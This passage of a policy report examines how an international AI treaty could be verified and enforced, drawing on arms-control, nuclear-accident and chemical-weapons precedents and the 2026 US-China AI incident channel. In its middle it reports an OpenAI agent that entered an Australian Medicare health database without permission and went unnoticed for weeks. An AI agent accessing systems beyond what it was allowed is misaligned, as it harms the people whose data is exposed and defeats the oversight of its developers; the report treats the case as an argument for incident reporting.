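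Ansari rates the readiness of 20 tools in all. The table shows some of those most relevant to a treaty.

| Tool | What it would do | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Count chips and check equipment | Usable now | Takes many inspectors |
| Power monitoring | Show that a site is doing heavy computing | Usable now for rough checks | Can't tell AI training from climate modelling |
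| Software that classifies workloads | Tell training from other work | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Chip registry and location checks | Show where chips are | Near-term | Owners may smuggle chips or fake locations |
| Meters built into chips | Count the computation done | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Show that a declared run is genuine | Needs research | No method yet both secure and practical |
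| Off-switches in chips | Stop unlicensed work | Needs research | Gives great power to whoever controls them |
| Joint approval by several governments | Block a run unless all agree | Speculative | No prototype |

Location checks are among the more promising methods. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply from a chip 8,000 km away arrives more than 50 milliseconds after the server sends the message. The difference in reply time between a chip in Europe and one in China is far larger than the few microseconds Belfield gives, which makes the method look better. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up the servers and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

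Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look, but not to accuse a government of cheating. If 10 jobs out of 1,000 were forbidden and the software misclassified 5 per cent of both the forbidden and the permitted jobs, it would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs but also flag about 50 permitted ones.

Ansari cites estimates that the built-in tools would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. If work had started in April 2026, the tools would have been in wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari thinks the few countries that make advanced chips might lose their dominance of the market as early as 2032, after which they could no longer require every new chip to include the tools. These ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work,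 and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed.

These devices don't have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could open and alter one chip, but altering thousands would be very expensive and would leave traces. Ansari therefore recommends the IAEA's standard, under which tampering should be evident afterwards. Detection that is far from certain can still deter cheating, as the race game showed. The bigger danger is that a government secretly changes the design at the factory, which would give every chip the same weakness.

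### Where chips differ from uranium

Private companies own most AI chips, which are numerous and don't give off radiation that a border guard could detect. Belfield replies that only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter, and that many steps in making these chips depend on between one and three companies. By comparison, at least six companies make each nuclear item on the international export-control list. Inspectors already work in commercial nuclear plants, so private ownership is not a new problem. The reply is convincing for new chips, but a registry started now would miss those already sold or smuggled.

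Software is harder to contain than uranium. Once someone steals or publishes a trained model, anyone can copy it, and no inspector can get it back. Belfield accepts this but argues that governments should apply controls before a model exists, because training needs huge, expensive equipment. Such controls would not help with models that are already public. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep new models inside their data centres, where inspectors could also monitor how people use them.

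Concern about trade secrets could prevent an agreement. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied for this reason against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has none. To protect secrets, Belfield would have inspectors check only randomly chosen chips for tampering with their monitoring equipment. The draft treaty goes much further, requiring American and Chinese inspectors to be present for every run above 10²² FLOP and to approve it. The treaty's technical staff could also examine all the code and data. They would work under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. But an inspector could still remember a good idea for training models, which may fit in one sentence.

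A treaty like this also divides states into haves and have-nots. Many countries resent the NPT because the five nuclear powers kept their weapons, and Belfield concedes that the Secure Chips Agreement might cause similar resentment. Countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would have to meet standards set mainly by the countries that make them. Belfield replies that American export controls already deny chips to some countries, and the agreement would give those countries a way to qualify for them. The agency would also have a duty to share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Belfield's argument would be stronger if the United States met the standards too.

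The draft treaty is fairer in one way, because its limits on training apply equally to the United States and China, but those two countries would also govern it.

The NPT is a poor precedent for inspecting the countries that lead in AI. IAEA inspectors work mainly in states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agreement would have to begin with the leading AI countries, because most frontier training takes place there. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer match, since inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases.

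For most other countries, the duties could be light. A state with very little nuclear material can sign a shorter safeguards agreement that spares it most reports and routine inspections. An AI agreement could let a country with no large cluster declare that fact each year and promise to give notice before anyone built one. Its government would still need a way to find out about planned clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, so the grid operator would know about it long before it opened. A cluster of 3,700 draws about five megawatts, no more than a large factory, so customs records of chip imports would probably be a better clue.

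## Agreeing limits and incident warnings between rivals, as in arms control

American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for decades while both countries kept their missiles ready to launch. The agreements that allowed these visits were narrow. Each side accepted a few limits that the other could check by counting, declared what it had, and ran a round-the-clock office for messages. Washington and Beijing have begun something similar for AI, starting with warnings and leaving limits for later.

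### What New START counted

New START, the last US-Russian treaty of this kind, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Every bomber counted as one warhead, although some can carry 20, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers and inspectors would have had nothing to count. The negotiators accepted a crude number because they couldn't check an accurate one. The best argument for limiting AI by training computation is also that it can be checked, even though it is a crude measure.

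| Tool | What each side did | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Listed its missiles, bombers and launchers every six months, with a unique number for each weapon | Lists of large data centres and their chips |
| Inspections | Accepted up to 18 a year at short notice | Visits to declared data centres |
| Notifications | Reported changes, and gave 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory | Notice before a large training run |
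| Joint commission | Met to settle technical disputes | A committee of testers from both countries |

Inspectors checked only a sample. Ten of the 18 yearly visits could be to bases with deployed weapons, where the team picked a missile and compared its warheads with the declaration. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on 5 per cent of its missiles, and inspectors checked one missile at random on each of the ten visits. The chance of missing every altered missile would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of detecting the violation within a year would be about 40 per cent. That is above the one-third at which restraint became worthwhile in the earlier race game.

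By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. In its September 2022 declaration Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

### The offices that carry the messages

The notifications went through two nuclear risk reduction centres, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987 and opened the next year. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. Duty officers exchange messages in fixed formats at any hour, so nobody has to negotiate the wording during a crisis. The centres are separate from the leaders' hotline and leave political decisions to others.

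The United States and Russia exchanged 25,000 notifications in New START's first twelve years, or about six a day. Most were routine, but they kept staff in practice and showed each side that the other was responding. An AI channel used only for emergencies would have neither benefit. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. A monthly exchange of routine facts, such as new models above an agreed size, would keep an AI channel in use between accidents.

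The centres also outlasted the Soviet Union, partly because they had permanent staff and a job under several agreements.

### A treaty that ended by suspension

New START had a ten-year term, which the parties extended by the maximum five years in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty's end. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few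 results* (2026).

Some warnings continued after inspections stopped. Both countries kept announcing missile launches during the suspension because a separate 1988 agreement required it. Incident warnings for AI should likewise have their own agreement, so that a dispute over limits doesn't stop them.

### Warning other countries after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found fallout on their shoes. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which now has more than 120 parties.

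The duty to notify applies when a release of radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. The convention sets no numerical threshold for this, so the government with the accident decides whether the release qualifies. A party to the convention must notify "forthwith" any state that the accident may physically affect, directly or through the IAEA. It then supplies the time, place and nature of the accident, the assumed cause, and the measurements that other countries need to protect people. Each party also names a competent authority and a contact point that is available at all times.

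That discretion is a weakness. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no government ever notified the others of an accident. The levels were harmless in the rest of Europe. Radiation sets off detectors, but an AI agent that quietly copies a foreign database may leave no trace the victim would notice, so an AI convention would depend even more on the developer's host government to give warning.

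The drafters could move quickly in 1986 because most countries with reactors already had a nuclear regulator, and plant operators already had to report to it. Very few governments can get equivalent reports from AI developers.

### The American-Chinese arrangement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Brookings, an American think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia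 Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The second attempt came out of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The table draws on AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

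| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

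The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference hardly matters in a political declaration, since both governments mean AI in general, but in a binding text a lawyer could argue that no "super intelligence incident" had ever happened.

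A bigger problem is that neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. On 20 September the two chief negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, had discussed warnings about major incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. That would be a high threshold, and each government would judge for itself whether an incident met it.

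Bessent and He lead the dialogue because it is part of the two countries' trade talks, and China's commerce ministry says they have already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men can get their president's attention, which the officials in Geneva may not have been able to do. But trade talks break down fairly often, and the current tariff truce runs only to January 2027. A risk reduction centre for AI would need its own agreement and staff who do not also negotiate trade.

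### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent previewed the next meeting in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that both sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Bessent also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

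Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when officials would negotiate them. Bessent was more specific in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then one that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These promises differ, because a drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second.

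The Chinese account is even vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no rule on military operations. Until both governments publish matching text, the military promise is best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation.

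A commitment to human control would also be difficult to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but nobody outside a command centre can tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. New START limited physical objects, such as missiles and launchers, for this reason.

The leaders met and produced statements of intent. None of these accounts describes the November session promised for the officials' dialogue, so it is unclear whether it took place. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, which probably made the officials' work harder.

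### Domestic reporting before foreign warnings

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. He said they could agree only after that on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. He also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes.

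Neither country has finished the first step. The United States still relies on state laws, and New York's might not have covered even the attack on Hugging Face. China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents on their own networks within hours, but the rules were not written for cases where a Chinese developer's agent breaks into someone else's network abroad.

The second step will be harder, because experts already disagree about the threshold. Triolo expected one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks and quickly refer anything that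 touched nuclear command systems to both leaders.

Triolo's trigger is better for early warning. If an agent reads a database without permission, its developer's controls have failed, and the next target could be a power grid. Triolo's trigger would also generate far more notices, which is an advantage for a channel that needs regular use. Chan's threshold would suit a second level at which officials must call instead of sending a form.

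A short form could give the time, the systems affected, the model's developer, whether the agent was still active, and an officer to call back. It would not need to include the model's design or the method of attack, which either government might use. Triolo thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government will file more readily if it knows its rival can't learn hacking methods from the form.

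Agreeing on the form would also show whether the two governments mean the same thing by basic terms. Before the September talks, Triolo told Reuters that a first meeting might try to agree on a definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian database of health data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, and the prime minister told the public thirteen days later.

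Different rules would have shortened each delay. The table gives ranges because OpenAI could have made its discovery at any point in August.

| Delay | Length | National duty | International notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days | Developers review their agents' outside connections every week | No help, because no one knew |
| From discovery to Australia's being told | 10 to 40 days | Developer reports to its own government within 72 hours | That government warns the affected state within 24 hours |

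With only the two reporting deadlines in place, Australia would have heard four days after OpenAI's discovery, or 48 to 78 days after the access. That is 6 to 36 days sooner than it actually heard. With the weekly review as well, OpenAI would have known by 25 June, the US government by 28 June and Australia by 29 June, within 11 days of the access instead of 84.

Most of the improvement comes from requiring developers to look for incidents. Legislators focus more on reporting deadlines, but these normally run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can still meet them all. A duty to review connections would mean some work for developers, since their agents may make millions of them, but software can filter out the expected ones. A company that lets agents use the internet ought to know what they have connected to.

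Australia's own laws would have done little. Its data-breach rules require organisations that hold personal information to report serious breaches, but an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The rules also put no duty on the foreign company whose system got in. Australia could require any developer that sells AI services there to report unauthorised access to Australian systems to the Australian government, which would bypass Washington. It could enforce this against OpenAI, which has Australian customers, but a developer with no business in the country could ignore it.

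The American-Chinese channel would not have helped either, because Australia is not part of it and the September texts include no promise to warn third countries.

### How long an agreement should last

Warnings can continue indefinitely, but a limit on AI development raises the question of when it should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, starts with how older treaties end. It covers the first US-Soviet Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the NPT, the ban on nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the two ozone treaties.

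None of these treaties specifies a result that would count as success and end the treaty. They mostly provide for a state that wants to leave early. That is sensible for most of their subjects, since nobody expects nuclear weapons, for example, to become safe. A limit on AI meant to allow time for safety research is different, because the research might succeed.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement to cap the computation used to train a model, and that some other states could still build fairly advanced AI. He uses four criteria to judge seven ways to relax the cap. Two of them are "accuracy", meaning that the condition for relaxing the cap tracks the real risk, and "sovereignty", meaning that states keep enough freedom to be willing to join.

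| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
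| Parties write the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates "no AI incidents" as highly verifiable, but he notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and that someone could stage incidents to keep the cap in place. The Australian case adds another difficulty, since a lack of known incidents may only mean that companies aren't looking.

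He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His recommended agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the parties haven't agreed on them by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A state can leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

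The two-stage design comes from the ozone treaties, but Finke would apply the cap from the start and leave only the exit for later. That seems right given how fast AI moves.

One weakness of the agreement is that it expires after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait. An automatic two-year extension, which the parties could cancel only together, would remove the incentive to stall. Some states would then hesitate to join, but they could still leave under the withdrawal clause.

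A cap fixed for five years would also allow increasingly capable models. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite, it falls by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years. A developer under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could by then train a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. The organisation would therefore need the power to lower the cap as well as raise it. Finke acknowledges that capabilities would continue to improve under a cap, but he discusses only how to raise it.

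### Testing the exit clause

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member that gave notice the same day would be free to respond when the data centre opened. A longer notice period would leave members bound while the outsider trained its model.

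The calculation assumes that members spot the construction on the first day. If they took two months, the outsider would have a two-month head start, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 29 days on 100,000 chips. So the notice period depends on how good the monitoring is, and a government that can't see foreign data centres early would want a shorter one.

North Korea's exit from the NPT shows a different weakness. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal (Finke's appendix incorrectly says six). North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during its dispute with the inspectors, and suspended its withdrawal in June with one day left. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed it had to wait only one more day. Finke notes that many members, including the United States, don't recognise the withdrawal.

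Finke's clause would allow the same manoeuvre, so the text should say that a state which cancels its notice must restart the notice period if it later decides to leave. It should also cover a state that breaks the rules and then leaves. The NPT doesn't clearly oblige a departing state to return the nuclear technology it received as a member. An AI agreement could require a departing state to stop using chips it bought under the agreement, and to admit inspectors until they had settled any open accusation. A determined government would refuse, but the others could agree in advance to stop selling it chips and spare parts.

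The United States followed the rules when it left the ABM Treaty. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its "supreme interests" at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the threat from terrorists and rogue states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia objected but had no way to challenge his reasons, because each party decided for itself what its supreme interests were.

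So a requirement to cite extraordinary events hardly restricts a powerful state, but it does force the government to explain itself, and the notice period gives others time to react. Russia had plenty of time, because the United States didn't put the first interceptors of its new system into silos until 2004. A state that left an AI agreement might already own all the chips it needed, and could train a forbidden model within a month. Its rivals would then get little more warning than the four months' notice, and they would probably spend those months preparing to race.

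A treaty can lock states in for longer. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, no state could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. Finke counts that treaty as a relative success, and he would omit the withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no outsider could build frontier AI. His appendix says Japan gave notice after 24 years, but it did so in December 1934, less than thirteen years after the signing. The treaty still restrained battleship construction for over a decade, though navies put more effort into cruisers, which it limited less strictly. Developers under a compute cap would similarly put more effort into whatever the cap left out.

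Russia stayed in New START but stopped carrying it out, which none of these clauses would have dealt with. An AI agreement also needs a rule for suspension. If one side suspends, the rule could let the other withhold the same kind of data, require both to keep up incident warnings, and end the agreement if inspections haven't resumed within, say, six months.

### Two powers or many

The case for starting with the United States and China is mostly practical. Their companies build nearly all the frontier models, so a limit needs both countries to achieve much, and the two alone would cover most of the danger. Even two governments find it hard to agree, and including 190 more in the September summit would not have produced larger results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's small results might already be close to the most that the relationship could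 bear, according to VOA.

China officially says that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that it is also willing to talk to Washington. On 28 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the new arrangement was closer to the American approach, which favours a narrow focus on safety. The spokesman repeated both points without answering the question, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. Beijing's actions suggest it accepts that a narrow channel is what it can get for now.

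The main objection to agreements between two rivals is that other states, such as Australia, bear the risks without having a say. The two powers may also agree on rules that suit their own companies, such as restrictions on everyone else's access to chips. Each could overlook incidents that harm only third countries, because the other would have no reason to complain.

Arms control treaties drafted by two rivals don't always extend to other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and put forward identical drafts in 1967. Other states then obtained changes, including a promise to negotiate on disarmament, and almost every country eventually joined. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, had no way for a third country to join. China's arsenal grew outside it, and Trump has wanted China in any new deal, which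 makes a replacement harder to negotiate.

An agreement between a few countries can grow if its text lets others join. Two countries are probably enough to begin limiting training, with a clause that opens the agreement to any state whose companies approach the threshold.

There is much less reason to restrict incident warnings to two countries. A warning requires little from the sender, and the affected state may be anywhere. Washington and Beijing could promise now to notify any country whose systems an AI agent from their territory has entered, using the same form and 24-hour deadline. Neither would have to reveal more to its rival, and smaller states would only need to name a contact office staffed day and night.

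## Writing international duties into national law

Treaties bind governments, and a government usually has to pass a law before a treaty duty applies to companies. If the United States promised to warn other countries of AI incidents within 24 hours, for example, OpenAI would not have to do anything new. Passing such a law can take decades, even for popular treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and about a third of its members have still not reported a complete law to carry it out.

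### From a signature to a fine

After a country ratifies a treaty, its constitution determines how the treaty takes effect in national law. In the Netherlands, a treaty provision that is precise enough for a judge to apply can take effect directly. In Britain, a treaty creates no duties for companies until Parliament passes an act to implement it.

Direct effect would not help much with AGI. A Dutch judge could apply a treaty ban on training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the treaty would probably not specify which office grants exceptions or how large the fine is. Almost every country would therefore need an act that creates the duty, sets the penalties and gives an authority its powers. Ministries would then write regulations setting the forms and deadlines, and the authority would collect reports and deal with its foreign counterparts.

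Legislators would also have to replace vague treaty language. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty on superintelligence explains that members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against countries that have not joined. Diplomats can accept that phrase, but a prosecutor could hardly charge a company with impeding reasonable measures, because the company could not have known in advance what they were.

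A state that fails to pass the laws a treaty requires still breaches the treaty. Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties.

But Article 27 does not help anyone in a national court. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row, because the police had not told them they could contact their consulate. Four years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation to comply, but held that the ruling was not domestic law binding on Texas. Congress passed no law to carry out the ruling, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

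An order to stop a training run could fail in the same way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers would face strict oversight above a compute threshold. If the body overseeing such a treaty ordered a pause, an American developer could ignore it unless Congress had already made such orders binding.

### Four routes to ratification

| | Who has to agree | How companies become liable | Likely obstacle to an AGI treaty |
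|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two-thirds of senators voting; or both houses; or the president alone | Usually an act of Congress | 34 senators can block a treaty |
| European Union | EU governments and the European Parliament, plus every member state if the treaty covers national powers | EU regulation or national law | Members keep control of national security |
| United Kingdom | The government, unless the House of Commons objects | Act of Parliament | Finding time for a bill |
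| China | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Laws and government regulations | Foreign access to secret sites |

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed. A president who can't get 67 votes can instead seek majorities in both houses, which is how the North American Free Trade Agreement was approved. The president can also make an agreement alone, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but a successor can leave it just as easily. An agreement made this way also can't normally create a licence or a criminal offence, so Congress would still have to legislate for most AGI duties.

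Federal law and treaties override conflicting American state laws. But a stricter state rule doesn't always conflict with a federal one, so Congress should specify whether states may go further. Otherwise developers and states could spend years litigating the question.

In the EU, who must ratify a treaty depends on its subject. The EU can make an agreement on its own if the agreement would affect common rules such as the AI Act. National security remains each member's responsibility, so a treaty that let inspectors into military data centres would probably need all 27 members to ratify it as well. That can cause long delays. In 2016 Wallonia, a region of Belgium, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada, and several national parliaments had still not ratified the agreement years after it took provisional effect. Negotiators could avoid such delays by putting military sites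 in a separate protocol.

The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. Britain normally changes its law before it ratifies. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and the government ratified the convention the following month. Changing the law first makes ratification slower, but the country is then ready to comply from the day the treaty binds it.

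In China, approval would probably be quick once the Communist Party's leaders had agreed, and the difficulty would come in carrying out the treaty. China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 states that carrying out a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest, which gives officials a reason under domestic law to turn inspectors away. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that reason would not excuse a breach. However, China has accepted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections, so it does not object to all foreign inspectors.

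### Chemical weapons laws after 28 years

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for AGI rules on private companies, because many of the chemicals it controls have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, and to make violations a crime. The criminal law must also cover the member's citizens abroad. Each member must name a national authority to deal with other governments and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and must tell the OPCW what laws it has passed.

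A plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it to the national authority, which sends the declaration to the OPCW. Above ten tonnes, the OPCW can also carry out routine inspections, usually on 48 hours' notice, and officials from the national authority accompany the inspectors. An AGI treaty could also use two thresholds, with a low one for declaring a data centre and a higher one for inspecting it.

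In 2013 OPCW members agreed on a basic set of legal measures that even a country with no chemical industry should adopt. These include definitions, controls on dangerous chemicals, penalties and a legal basis for regulations. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the latest figures on implementation.

| Measure in place on 31 July 2025 | Parties, out of 193 |
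|---|---|
| National authority | 192 |
| At least some implementing law | 166 |
| Law covering all the basic measures | 130 |
| Full protection for confidential information | 127 |
| Full legal access for inspectors | 118 |

The last two rows cover additional measures for countries with plants to declare, so some countries that lack these measures may still be in full compliance. The middle row applies to every country. Its count rose from 107 in 2013 to 130, or just under two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 countries would need until about 2058.

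Only Somalia has no national authority. A government can name an office by letter, but it needs a majority and parliamentary time to pass a law. Under an AGI treaty, nearly all member states would therefore probably name a contact point long before they gave that office any powers. Some national authorities don't know what their own country's law contains, because other ministries don't tell them when it changes.

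Countries report these figures themselves, and the OPCW usually keeps a country's old status if the country doesn't reply. Of the 27 countries that had reported no law at all, only nine answered the 2025 request for an update. Some of the other 18 may have passed laws without telling the OPCW.

A missing law matters even in a country without a chemical plant, because somebody could set up there to avoid prosecution. The same is true of a country without a frontier AI developer. The basic measures also don't ensure that inspections happen, because inspections need money. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported restoring the number of industry inspections to 241.

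### The American act and its limits

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* until 18 months later. President Clinton issued the order to carry out the act (reprinted in the US Code) in June 1999, and the Commerce Department published its rules for industry that December. For the 32 months between ratification and those rules, the United States had no complete system for imposing the treaty's reporting duties on its own chemical companies.

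The US Code makes it illegal to wilfully refuse entry to inspectors. But if a company withholds consent, the government must get a warrant before the inspection. For a routine inspection of a declared plant, an administrative warrant is enough, and a judge can grant one without evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, which another country demands because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

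This conflicted with the treaty less than it sounds, because the convention's drafters had anticipated it. During a challenge inspection, a government must allow the greatest possible access while taking into account its constitutional duties on searches and property. An AGI treaty should include a similar clause, because American courts may create the exception anyway if it doesn't.

Other limits are harder to defend. The president may refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, but the convention contains no such general exception, so a refusal could be legal in the United States and still break the treaty. American law also bars inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. Companies like this rule because a sample can reveal how they make a product. But if every country had the same rule, inspectors who suspected a government of cheating would have to rely on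 laboratories in that government's territory.

### A chemical weapons charge for a burned thumb

Congress copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon into criminal law, and prosecutors later applied it to a personal dispute that the treaty's negotiators are unlikely to have had in mind. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her best friend's child. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, hoping to give her a rash. The friend's only injury was a burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

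In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that the federal law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover a woman's attempt to injure her husband's lover with chemicals. American states normally prosecute local crimes, and the court would not read a federal law as taking over that role unless Congress had clearly said so. According to *Bond, Clear Statement Requirements, and Political Process*, the decision extended this rule, which courts had developed for purely domestic laws, to laws that carry out treaties.

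Bond asked the court to limit or overrule a 1920 decision about a treaty to protect migratory birds, which held that Congress may pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even if it would otherwise lack the power. The majority avoided deciding whether to do so, but ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* reports that the concurring justices thought the act did cover her and was unconstitutional for that reason.

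A law on frontier AI should be easier to defend against a constitutional challenge. Companies train models on imported chips and sell them in every state, so Congress could rely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce. The government gave up that argument in the trial court in Bond's case. Congress should cite both its commerce power and its power to implement treaties, and state that the law applies even if all the training takes place in one state. It should also define the offence narrowly enough that a student experimenting with a small model can't commit it by accident.

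### Three AGI duties as national law

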